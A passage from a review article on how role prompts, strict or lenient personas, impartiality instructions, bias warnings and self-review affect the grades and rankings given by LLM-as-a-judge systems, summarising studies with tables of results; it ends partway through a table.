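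Giving the judge a role can also improve its ranking. On RAG24, every role brought Llama 3.1 70B's ranking closer to the human one. Checking only the individual grades would have missed this, because the judge's agreement with humans on those changed by at most 0.015. The top of the ranking improved most. Rank-biased overlap, which gives the top places the most weight and equals 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.64 without a role to at least 0.98 with seven of the eight role prompts.

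Some systems moved much further than average, one of them by 32 places. On DL20, the most affected systems included three that use neural language models to rank or rerank documents (bigIR-DCT-T5-F, pash_r1 and fr_pass_roberta). They moved by about four places on average and by as many as 27. On RAG24, the most affected were pipelines that combine search with text generation, submitted under names beginning "iiia_standard" and "ielab", which moved by four to nine places on average. The researchers did not test whether these types of system are more sensitive in general. Most of the largest movements occurred with the small judges.

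The direction in which a system moved also depended on the judge. The system moved the same way under all six judges in only seven of the 472 combinations of system and role prompt on DL20, and in none on RAG24. Two of the seven involved fr_pass_roberta, which rose by more than four places on average under each version of the orthogonal role. For nearly all the other combinations, no fixed correction could undo the role's effect.

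### A role that changes the criterion

A role can change what the judge measures. The evidence-verification role, for example, includes an instruction to penalise speculative or unsubstantiated claims "even when topically related". A page that answers the query without supporting its claims should therefore get a lower grade, though it is just as relevant.

Under this role, GPT-4o's agreement with the human assessors fell by 0.080 on DL20 and 0.116 on RAG24, its largest drop on each collection. This doesn't show that GPT-4o judged badly, because the assessors had graded relevance, and a judge that faithfully followed the new instruction would disagree with them more often. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, rising by 0.016 or less. The short summaries may have hidden part of the effect, since they probably left out much of the sourcing that the judge was supposed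 to check.

This experiment can't separate the effect of the assessor's identity from that of the instruction about evidence. That would take a third prompt with the instruction alone. The global assessor role is closer to an identity without instructions, and its job title is nearly the same as the one Thomas and colleagues had tried. It raised agreement with the human assessors in 3 of 12 tests.

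### Expert roles checked against real experts

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving a judge an expert role makes it agree more with people who hold that job. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 requests in its own field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs with and without a short role added to its usual instructions, such as "You are also a clinical psychologist."

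| Question | Dietetics: no role | Dietetics: expert role | Mental health: no role | Mental health: expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

With the expert role, the judge's agreement with the experts on overall preference rose by 4 points in both fields, but that is only one verdict out of 25 in each. The experts agreed with one another on 75% of overall preferences in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so even with the role, the judge agreed with them less often than they agreed with each other. In a follow-up with ten lay people per field, their agreement with the judge fell from 80% to 76% when it had the expert role, again a difference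 of one verdict in each field. These results fit the idea that the role moves the judge towards experts and away from the public, but the differences are far too small to establish it.

The large fall on clarity in mental health amounts to about three verdicts. Each request came with two of the specific questions, spread over five categories, so each category had only about ten comparisons. The written explanations still suggest a plausible cause. The psychologists wanted short, simple answers that would not overwhelm a client, while GPT-4 often treated detail as clarity. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the expert role strengthened its preference for technical answers. If so, the model had adopted a common image of how experts write, which differs from what these experts value.

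*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) is a larger and newer test, though without human experts. It tested six roles on five small judge models, which were shown the correct answer and had to decide whether another answer was right. Two of the roles concerned strictness and leniency, and the other four stressed industry practice, logic, safety or helpfulness. Each accuracy figure is based on 64,824 verdicts.

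These four roles made almost no difference for the two strongest judges. When the judges gave one-word verdicts, Qwen3-14B lost at most 0.2 percentage points, Phi-4 gained at most 0.3, Phi-4-mini lost between 0.5 and 1.5, and Qwen3-4B gained between 0.8 and 2.2. Phi-4-mini lost 4 points with the safety role when it could reason at length first. Qwen3-4B also gained from both the strict and the lenient role, so the content of the roles probably doesn't explain its gains. Expertise may add little when a judge already has the correct answer, so the effects may be different for essays or advice.

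### Grading as a particular kind of reader

Some prompts tell the judge to grade as the intended reader would, and its accuracy is measured against that reader's own verdict. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether models given a description of a real person could predict which of two responses that person would prefer. The best judge, GPT-4, was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 95% on a dataset where one response plainly matched a detail in the description, but only 59% when predicting people's reactions to distressing news stories.

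Even when a model predicts correctly, the description may have helped little. On PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time with the full description. It did equally well when Dong and colleagues gave it only the least informative detail, so it was probably choosing the answer most people would like. On opinion surveys, however, the full description raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

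Dong and colleagues attribute the judge's errors to descriptions that say too little about the question being asked. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't tell you their favourite drink. People had the same difficulty: on 300 survey questions, the majority verdict of three people was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Asking the judge how certain it was helped to identify the reliable cases. When GPT-4 rated its certainty on the surveys at 80 or more out of 100, it was right 80% of the time, but this covered only about one case in six.

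Matching a group is a different task from matching one person, because members of a group disagree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, therefore compared the judge's spread of probabilities over a five-point scale with the spread of ratings in the group it was told to represent. They used 23 open models and ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from 971 people. Their similarity score is

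s = 1 − EMD/4

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability out of place multiplied by the number of scale points it has to move. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Among the 12 models trained to follow instructions, naming the group helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect was close to zero, but the effects went in opposite directions for different groups. When these judges rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black annotator lowered their similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to shifting about 30% of the ratings one point in the wrong direction. Similarity fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators.

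The roles exaggerated differences between groups of annotators or created differences where there were almost none. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but giving the judges the role of a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the role of a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Leaving out the role doesn't make a judge neutral either, since every instruction-trained judge without one gave ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, and closer to those of college graduates than to those of people with less education.

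Roles defined by a reader's knowledge are also hard for a model to play, because it can't easily set aside what it understands. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) had a model simulate patients reading hospital discharge instructions. The model overestimated how well people understood long documents, and it matched groups with similar answers better than groups with varied ones. In *JRE-L* (2025), a study of science journalism, models rated an article with unexplained jargon about as readable as a plainer version. The researchers instead had a smaller, weaker model read each article and take notes, and judged readability from the quality of the notes.

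### Expert roles when models answer questions

Much of the enthusiasm for expert roles comes from prompts that ask a model to answer questions rather than grade text, and the evidence there is also mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks with known answers. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and sometimes lowered it when the expertise was in the wrong field.

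Expert roles change the style of answers more consistently than their accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and a Claude model graded the answers out of 5. With the most carefully chosen roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, so the overall average barely changed. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also found more expert depth in most models, along with more fabrication. Instruction following got worse in all eight models tested. These studies don't measure judging, but a role that makes a model write more technically could plausibly also make it favour technical writing, as Szymanski and colleagues suspected of their judge.

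### Choosing between a role and a criterion

Before adding a role, a prompt writer can try to write out the instruction the role is meant to convey. For the psychologist role, that might be "Prefer the answer that a client under stress could follow, and count unnecessary detail against it." Once the criteria include that sentence, the job title adds little, and the judge no longer has to infer what psychologists mean by clarity.

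A role is worth including when it adds information that the criteria lack. Most often, that information is who the text is for, since surgeons and their patients differ in what they find clear. Even then, the prompt can state the audience directly ("the readers have no medical training") without asking the judge to impersonate it. If the writer keeps a role, any instruction about what to reward belongs with the criteria, so that people who use the grades can see what the grades measure.

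## Telling the judge to be strict or lenient

A role can describe an attitude to grading instead of a profession, as in "a strict examiner" or "a supportive teacher". The judge is meant to choose the lower or higher grade when a text could deserve either, but the role adds no knowledge of the subject. It may only shift grades down or up, or it may also change how well the judge tells good texts from weak ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that refuse unsafe requests, where the prompt mostly changes how readily a model refuses. Strict roles seem to work similarly, mostly lowering the grades.

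### A strict judge and a lenient judge on the same texts

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested neutral, strict and lenient judge prompts on six models: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. The judges graded 600 Korean essays for content, organisation and expression, and 700 English summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. All scores ran from 1 to 5. Two people had graded each essay and three had graded each summary. The table gives averages over the six judges.

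| | Essays: average score | Essays: RMSE | Essays: Spearman | Summaries: average score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.486 | | | 4.285 | | |
| Neutral prompt | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict prompt | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient prompt | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |

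The strict prompt lowered the average essay score by 0.61 points and the average summary score by 0.26, and the RMSE rose on both tasks. The rankings hardly changed. Spearman correlation fell by 0.005 on the essays and 0.011 on the summaries, and both differences could be due to chance. No judge's correlation changed by more than 0.05 on either task, and it rose in 5 of the 12 combinations of judge and task.

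The strict prompt seems to have added error almost entirely by shifting grades down by a similar amount. Without the average bias, the RMSE on the essays would be about 0.63 with the neutral prompt and 0.62 with the strict one. On the summaries, it would rise slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. These figures are rough because they combine averages over six different judges.

The effect varied greatly between judges. On the essays, the strict prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's RMSE from 0.52 to 1.20, but Gemma 3 4B's only from 0.60 to 0.62. A correction that suits one judge would therefore be wrong for another.

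### How much the lenient prompt did

Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient role has only about a tenth of the strict role's effect. They report shifts of +0.086 on the essays and −0.057 on the summaries for the lenient judges, against −0.754 and −0.613 for the strict ones. But these are distances from the human average, not from the neutral judges. The strict judges' essay average, for example, is 0.75 below the human average but only 0.61 below the neutral judges' average. Measured from the neutral judges, the shifts look quite different:

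| | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | −0.61 | −0.26 |
| Lenient prompt | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The lenient prompt's effect was over a third as large as the strict prompt's on the essays and slightly larger on the summaries.

The summary figures have a further problem, because the "neutral" summary prompt also assigned the role of a "strict and consistent evaluator". A neutral prompt without that role might have produced higher scores, which would make the strict effect larger and the lenient effect smaller. The word "strict" may not have mattered much. When Song and colleagues had two judges with a balanced prompt discuss each summary, their average was 3.964, only 0.03 higher than with the "neutral" prompt. But the discussion itself could have changed the scores, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

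The lenient judges had the lowest RMSE on both tasks, partly because the neutral judges had graded below the human average. Even without the average bias, the lenient judges would have a lower RMSE than the neutral ones (about 0.58 against 0.63 on the essays and 0.49 against 0.59 on the summaries). But with harsher human graders, the strict prompt could have had the lowest RMSE.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, describe this dependence with a simple formula. Let Δ be the neutral judge's average score minus the human average, and let D be the shift that a new wording causes. The change in the judge's distance from the human average is

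A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

A negative A means the judge has moved closer to the human level. For the summaries, Δ is −0.35. The lenient shift of +0.29 gives an A of −0.29, and the strict shift of −0.26 gives an A of +0.26. This matches the change in RMSE, which fell under the lenient instruction and rose under the strict one.

Zhang and Li tested the idea by making prompts ruder or more deferential, with eight judges grading how relevant 3,498 passages were to search queries. When the change of tone narrowed the gap between a judge's average grade and the human average, agreement with the human grades tended to rise. The Spearman correlation between the change in this gap and the change in kappa was −0.68, with the two measured on different queries. Most judges barely reacted to tone. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been too generous. Both very rude and very deferential prompts made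 it stricter, which raised its kappa by about 0.05.

The rankings of passages changed less than kappa did. NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first ten results put relevant passages at the top, changed by at most 0.011 on average. The full order changed more, with Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings as low as 0.743 in one case. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone may not have been the only cause.

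The lenient prompt in Song and colleagues' study lowered Spearman correlation by 0.026 on the essays and 0.041 on the summaries, more than the strict prompt did. On the summaries, this may be partly because the lenient judges gave an average score of 4.23 out of 5, which left little room to separate good summaries from excellent ones.

### Role or scoring rule?

Neither prompt isolated the effect of the role, because both also contained rules about which scores to give.

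| Case | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, by default | 3 or lower without specific evidence of quality | 3 or higher without an obvious flaw |
| Essay with weaknesses | consider 1 or 2 for a major flaw | consider 4 if the essay meets the criterion overall |
| Summary, by default | low scores without clear evidence of quality | 3 or higher without an obvious failure |
| Summary with invented facts | 1 for consistency | penalise only clear inventions |

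If an essay has no particular strength and no obvious flaw, a judge that follows these rules gives it at most 3 under the strict prompt and at least 3 under the lenient one, regardless of the judge's attitude. The strict essay prompt also left out the neutral prompt's instruction to use the whole scale from 1 to 5.

Separating the effect of the role from that of the rules would take four prompts: neutral, role only, rules only, and both together. Song and colleagues tested only the neutral prompt and the one with both. The comparison would also have to account for prompt length, since *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer, more detailed prompts tend to make judges stricter.

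Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that a strict role combined with strict rules lowers grades. We don't yet know how much the word "strict" would lower them by itself.

### Why discussion did not cancel the two roles out

Song and colleagues were mainly interested in judges that discuss a text before settling on a score. A strict and a lenient copy of the same model each graded the text, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two.

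After discussion between the strict and lenient judges, the average grade was closer to the strict judge's than to the lenient judge's. On the essays, the two judges averaged 2.73 and 3.57 when working alone, and the average after discussion was 2.90, below the midpoint of 3.15. On the summaries, the average after discussion was 3.83, below the midpoint of 3.95.

The instructions for the discussion may be one reason. On the essays, the strict judge could raise a score that had been too harsh, but the lenient judge had to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The strict judge also had to ignore strengths it could not verify in the text. The instructions for the summaries were more even, telling each judge to correct its own excesses, and the shortfall was about half as large (0.12 points, compared with 0.25 on the essays). The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

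Criticism may also be easier to support than praise, because a strict judge can point to a specific fault, such as a spelling mistake or a missing argument. A lenient judge often has to defend its score by saying that nothing is seriously wrong, and no single passage can show that.

When Song and colleagues hid the scores and let the judges exchange only reasons, the final averages fell further, to 2.77 on the essays and 3.67 on the summaries. The drop therefore probably did not come from the lenient judge copying the other judge's lower score.

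The drift did not affect every model. On the essays, GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the discussion, while Gemma 3 27B's stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human average.

The researchers blame the opposing roles more than the discussion. Their explanation fits the level of the scores, because two neutral judges in discussion ended only 0.10 points below a single neutral judge on the essays and 0.03 above it on the summaries. It fits the essay rankings less well, because discussion between neutral judges lowered Spearman correlation from 0.504 to 0.451, and opposing roles lowered it further to 0.424. About two thirds of the drop appeared without any strict or lenient role.

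### Strictness when the judge has the correct answer

SLMJury, by Laddha and colleagues, tested strict and lenient personas on questions with right or wrong answers, which leave less room than an essay for a stricter or more generous reading. Its five small judges were given the correct answer to each question, and software checked their verdicts. The questions came from eight sets covering mathematics, science and general reasoning.

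The researchers put each of the six roles before the same task instructions. The strict role was a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises vagueness and missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. The lenient role was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and forgives minor errors. The other four also included rules about what to reward, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a role either.

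The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with the strict and lenient roles. Each judge either gave a one-word verdict or could reason at length first.

| Judge | One word: no role | One word: strict | One word: lenient | Reasoning: no role | Reasoning: strict | Reasoning: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
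| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The roles made little difference to most judges' accuracy, with two large exceptions. The lenient role lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the model answered in one word, and the strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's by about 12 when the model reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues think the lenient Llama accepted reasonable attempts as correct, while the strict Phi-4-mini rejected correct answers. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, but they don't show which kind of error increased.

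The instructions also conflicted. The task was to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning, yet the strict role told the judge to penalise missing steps, and the lenient role told it to give credit for partly correct reasoning, which a judge can't do if it can return only "correct" or "incorrect". Qwen3-14B apparently followed the task and ignored the role, which is the right behaviour here but would be wrong if the user wanted a different standard.

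### A real change of standard and a mere rewording

A good judge should change its verdicts when the standard changes, but not when the same standard is reworded. Weng and colleagues tested safety judges for both. They first compared the judges' verdicts across equivalent rewrites of a policy. They then gave each judge a strict and a lenient version of the policy and counted how many verdicts on 200 records of AI agents' actions changed.

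Both versions covered the same six kinds of harm but set different thresholds for "unsafe". Under the strict policy, sharing any user data was unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if the disclosure caused significant harm. The strict policy told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient policy told it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

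Switching the instruction from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the five judges' verdicts, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". Rewrites that kept the meaning had a much smaller effect in the earlier test. Even for the judge it affected most, the most disruptive kind of rewrite changed only 10.4 more verdicts per 100 than an identical rerun did. Weng and colleagues' own figures show a large gap, although they say that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

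Some verdicts should stay the same under both standards, so the direction in which a judge's verdicts change isn't enough to show that it has applied the new standard well. Each record has two human labels, one given under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. A record is clear if its labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed for the four smaller judges.

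| Judge | All 200 records | 150 clear records | 50 ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Most of the changes were on clear records, although only the ambiguous ones would have changed if the judges had followed the human labels. Claude Haiku changed its verdict almost as often on clear records as on ambiguous ones. A judge can therefore change verdicts in the right direction but change too many of them, though some of the changes on clear records may be legitimate, since the human annotators had not worked from these two policies.

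Smaller edits did not always affect verdicts in proportion to how much they changed the policy's meaning. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" weakens a policy, yet for each of the four smaller judges it changed fewer verdicts than moving the exceptions to the front, which was supposed to change nothing. In one case, Claude Haiku judged it unsafe for an agent to collect a competitor's prices when the policy used "must not", but safe when it used "is prohibited from".

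Even irrelevant details can make a judge stricter. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review dates to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". GPT-5.4-mini changed the most verdicts, but it was the least consistent on identical reruns. Claude Haiku was rarely inconsistent, and all seven of its changes were towards "unsafe".

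These policies gave the judge a written threshold and a rule for doubtful cases, without assigning it a strict or lenient personality. That was nearly always enough to change a third or more of the verdicts. Someone who wants a stricter judge can therefore state the stricter standard directly.

### Using strictness to spread out high scores

Telling a judge to be strict is most tempting when it gives almost everything a high grade, as models often do when they review scientific papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Two models that read only the text gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. *PRAIB* (2026) also found that model reviewers give far more scores of 7 and 8 than people do.

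*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) explains why such a narrow range is a problem. Suppose a judge squeezes texts whose true quality runs from 1 to 10 evenly into scores from L to H, and reports scores in steps of g. A difference of one step in the reported score then corresponds to a difference in quality of

9g / (H − L)

For whole-number scores from 7 to 9, that is 4.5 points. Texts closer in quality than this can easily receive the same score.

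A strict prompt is useful here only if it lowers the scores of weak texts more than those of strong ones. Taking a point off every score would turn a range of 7 to 9 into 6 to 8, which is just as narrow. Rules about what a text must do to earn a high score seem more likely to help than a general request to be harsh, but they don't always work. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5-mini to apply a critical standard and gave it an example paper for each possible score, but it still overrated papers that human reviewers had scored low. Whoever adds a strict prompt should therefore check that the scores have spread out and that the ranking still matches human judgments, not just that the average has fallen.

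Strictness also makes sense when wrongly passing a text would do more harm than wrongly failing it. A safety check might tell the judge to "choose unsafe when in doubt", deliberately accepting the risk of failing safe texts to avoid passing unsafe ones.

Old pass marks no longer apply once the prompt is made stricter. With a pass mark of 3, the average essay in Song and colleagues' study would pass under the neutral prompt and fail under the strict one. Grades from before and after the change are also no longer comparable, so a lower average could be mistaken for a decline in the texts. New pass marks have to be set separately for each judge, using texts that people have graded. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-graded essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. The calibration should use the exact prompt that will be used for grading, because rewording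 the rubric can change which judges are the strictest. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' order from harshest to most generous stayed much the same under two wordings in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), but changed considerably in English (0.56).

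## Telling the judge to be impartial

Unlike a strict or lenient prompt, which openly changes the standard, a request for impartiality is meant to keep the standard the same and stop irrelevant features, such as which text comes first, from influencing the verdict. Prompt writers attempt this in three ways that work differently, though studies often call all of them "debiasing".

An impartiality instruction is general, such as "be as objective as possible". A named-bias warning is an instruction to disregard one specific feature, such as length. In self-review, the judge gives a verdict, then receives a second prompt to check that verdict for bias and decide again.

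### What each method could change

An instruction to be impartial adds no information about the texts or the criteria. It doesn't identify which features are irrelevant, and a judge that favours neatly formatted answers may not treat this preference as a bias. At most, the instruction might lead the model to use what it learned about unfair grading during training. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that strong models have this knowledge but don't use it by default when they grade.

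A warning that names a specific bias works more like a grading criterion. If the prompt includes a warning that a citation doesn't make a claim true, the judge can look for citations and discount them. But the warning gives no measure of how strong the judge's own preference is, so the judge may correct too little or too much. Position bias is especially hard to correct, because the judge sees the two texts in only one order and can't compare its choice with the one it would have made in the other order.

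In self-review, the judge reasons again with its earlier verdict in view. It still has to guess why it chose as it did, and its explanation may leave out the real cause. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues, such as a text's supposed origin, without acknowledging them.

A judge model can also recognise a bias and still be swayed by it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked two older models to spot biases in judging prompts. GPT-4-Turbo always recognised the bandwagon effect, in which a claim about what most people prefer sways the judge, and Claude 3.5 recognised it 92% of the time. When the researchers added such a claim to the judge prompt, GPT-4-Turbo kept its original verdict on 64% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 on 61%. Without the claim, they repeated their verdicts 86% and 92% of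 the time on similar pairs. Ye and colleagues recommend adding "protective phrases" to judge prompts, but their main results don't measure whether such phrases work.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about the underlying mechanism in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and recorded the internal activity of three open models as they graded. Each type of cue shifted this activity in a characteristic direction. Adding the shift while the model graded an answer without the cue biased the score, and subtracting it in a biased case brought the score close to normal.

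The penalty for negative cues persisted across all four versions of the judge prompt (strict or not, with or without step-by-step reasoning). The strict wording lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 out of 10, so a prompt can change grades substantially without removing a bias. This doesn't show that no wording can remove a bias, because Xu and colleagues varied strictness and reasoning, not impartiality, and an instruction also changes a model's internal activity.

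### No direct test of the word "impartial"

No published experiment appears to test the effect of adding or removing only the word "impartial". The closest comparisons change something else as well. Yagubyan's two prompts, for example, differed in both their wording about fairness and their step-by-step instructions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) has one prompt for an "impartial evaluator" and another for an "expert evaluator", but the expert also has to compare the answers on five dimensions.

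Other studies include a request for fairness in every prompt, so they can show that bias remained but not whether the request reduced it. For example, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first answer and that Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer had the label "Assistant A", despite the MT-Bench prompt's warnings about order and names.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in pointwise grading. They wrote 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made versions of each with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two open models from 2024 graded them from 1 to 10, with a prompt telling them not to penalize grammar, style or informal English. The changes made little difference in mathematics and programming. But on the essays, Llama 3.3 70B took off an average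 of 1.90 points for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20 and 0.90.

Jadhav and colleagues correctly conclude that prompting failed to remove the bias, but they didn't grade the essays without the instruction, so the instruction may have halved the penalty or done nothing. Some of the penalty may also be legitimate, since an argument can lose precision when rewritten in slang, and the researchers don't report an independent check that the essays kept their content.

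### Warnings and self-review on seven biases

The most detailed comparison of named-bias warnings and self-review is the October 2026 study by Yin and colleagues. Three judges each graded 500 items for each of seven biases, at temperature zero. For position bias, the study measured consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. For the other six, it measured accuracy, the share of items on which the judge chose the correct answer even though the item was designed to steer it towards a wrong one.

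Four of the test sets came from earlier work and covered position, verbosity, the bandwagon effect and sentiment (a preference for a positive tone). The researchers built the other three by having a model rewrite pairs of answers. For authority bias, the model added invented citations to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. In one pair, about leaving a phone to charge past 100%, the right answer says that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites a made-up 2021 paper on phones dying. For confidence bias, the model made the wrong answer sound certain and the right one hesitant. For formatting bias, it laid out a wrong mathematical solution like a textbook and put the right one in plain text.

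The standard prompt already included a general instruction to avoid bias and be as objective as possible, so the table shows the effect of a named-bias warning or a self-review compared with that prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6: standard | warning | self-review | gpt-oss-120b: standard | warning | self-review | Gemma 4 26B: standard | warning | self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
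| Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
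| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

Warnings helped most against invented citations, raising accuracy by 12 points for Claude Opus and gpt-oss and by 24 for Gemma, whose accuracy had been close to chance. For the other biases, the gains were small or absent. The verbosity warning changed accuracy by about one point in either direction, and the formatting warning lowered it slightly for all three judges. Overall, warnings improved accuracy in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one, so the paper overstates the improvements when it calls them "consistent".

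Claude Opus's consistency fell from 87.4% to 85.6% when the prompt warned against position bias, but this could be chance. The paper gives three figures for the same judge's position consistency after self-review, and they range from 91.2% to 92.6% even though the set-ups were nearly identical. The 1.8-point drop isn't much larger than that 1.4-point spread, so it is only weak evidence that the warning harmed this judge's consistency, and nothing suggests that it helped.

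Self-review raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations; the exception was position bias in gpt-oss. The largest gain was for Gemma on verbosity, from 76.4% to 91.6%, where the warning had not helped. The verbosity items are mathematics problems, so a warning that long answers aren't always right doesn't help a judge that has missed an arithmetic error, but rechecking the answers might. With invented citations, the wrong claim is often a popular misconception that the model can recognise once it stops relying on the source.

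The judge could not write an explanation under the standard prompt but was asked to reason step by step during self-review, so part of the benefit of self-review may come from the extra reasoning rather than from looking for bias. A second pass in which the judge was only asked to check its answer would show how much looking for bias adds, but the study doesn't include one.

### Why self-review missed the invented citations

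On authority bias, self-review was less effective than the warning for all three judges. Claude Opus got 106 of the 500 items wrong with the standard prompt. Self-review corrected 28 of these and the warning corrected 62. Self-review changed no right verdicts to wrong ones, while the warning changed about three, judging by the overall accuracy.

One item asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer said, hesitantly, that vaccines and autism are not linked, and the wrong one said that the paper had documented a link. During its review, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but still found no bias in its choice of the wrong answer, reasoning that this answer addressed the question more directly.

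The review prompt made this outcome more likely because it asked the judge to report bias only on clear evidence and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. It also focused on why the judge reached its verdict. A judge can choose a false answer for reasons other than bias, so it may report no bias and leave the error in place. The warning, by contrast, affected the judge's initial reading of the citation.

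Recognising a verdict as its own doesn't seem to be why a judge defends it. When Yin and colleagues presented Claude's verdicts as another model's work, the result changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases.

### Reviewing a verdict without naming the bias

People who use judges often don't know which bias to expect. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two other kinds of self-review with Claude Opus. In one, they asked it only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. In the other, they listed all seven biases without saying which one applied.

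| Bias | Standard prompt | Review: right bias named | Review: no bias named | Review: all seven listed |
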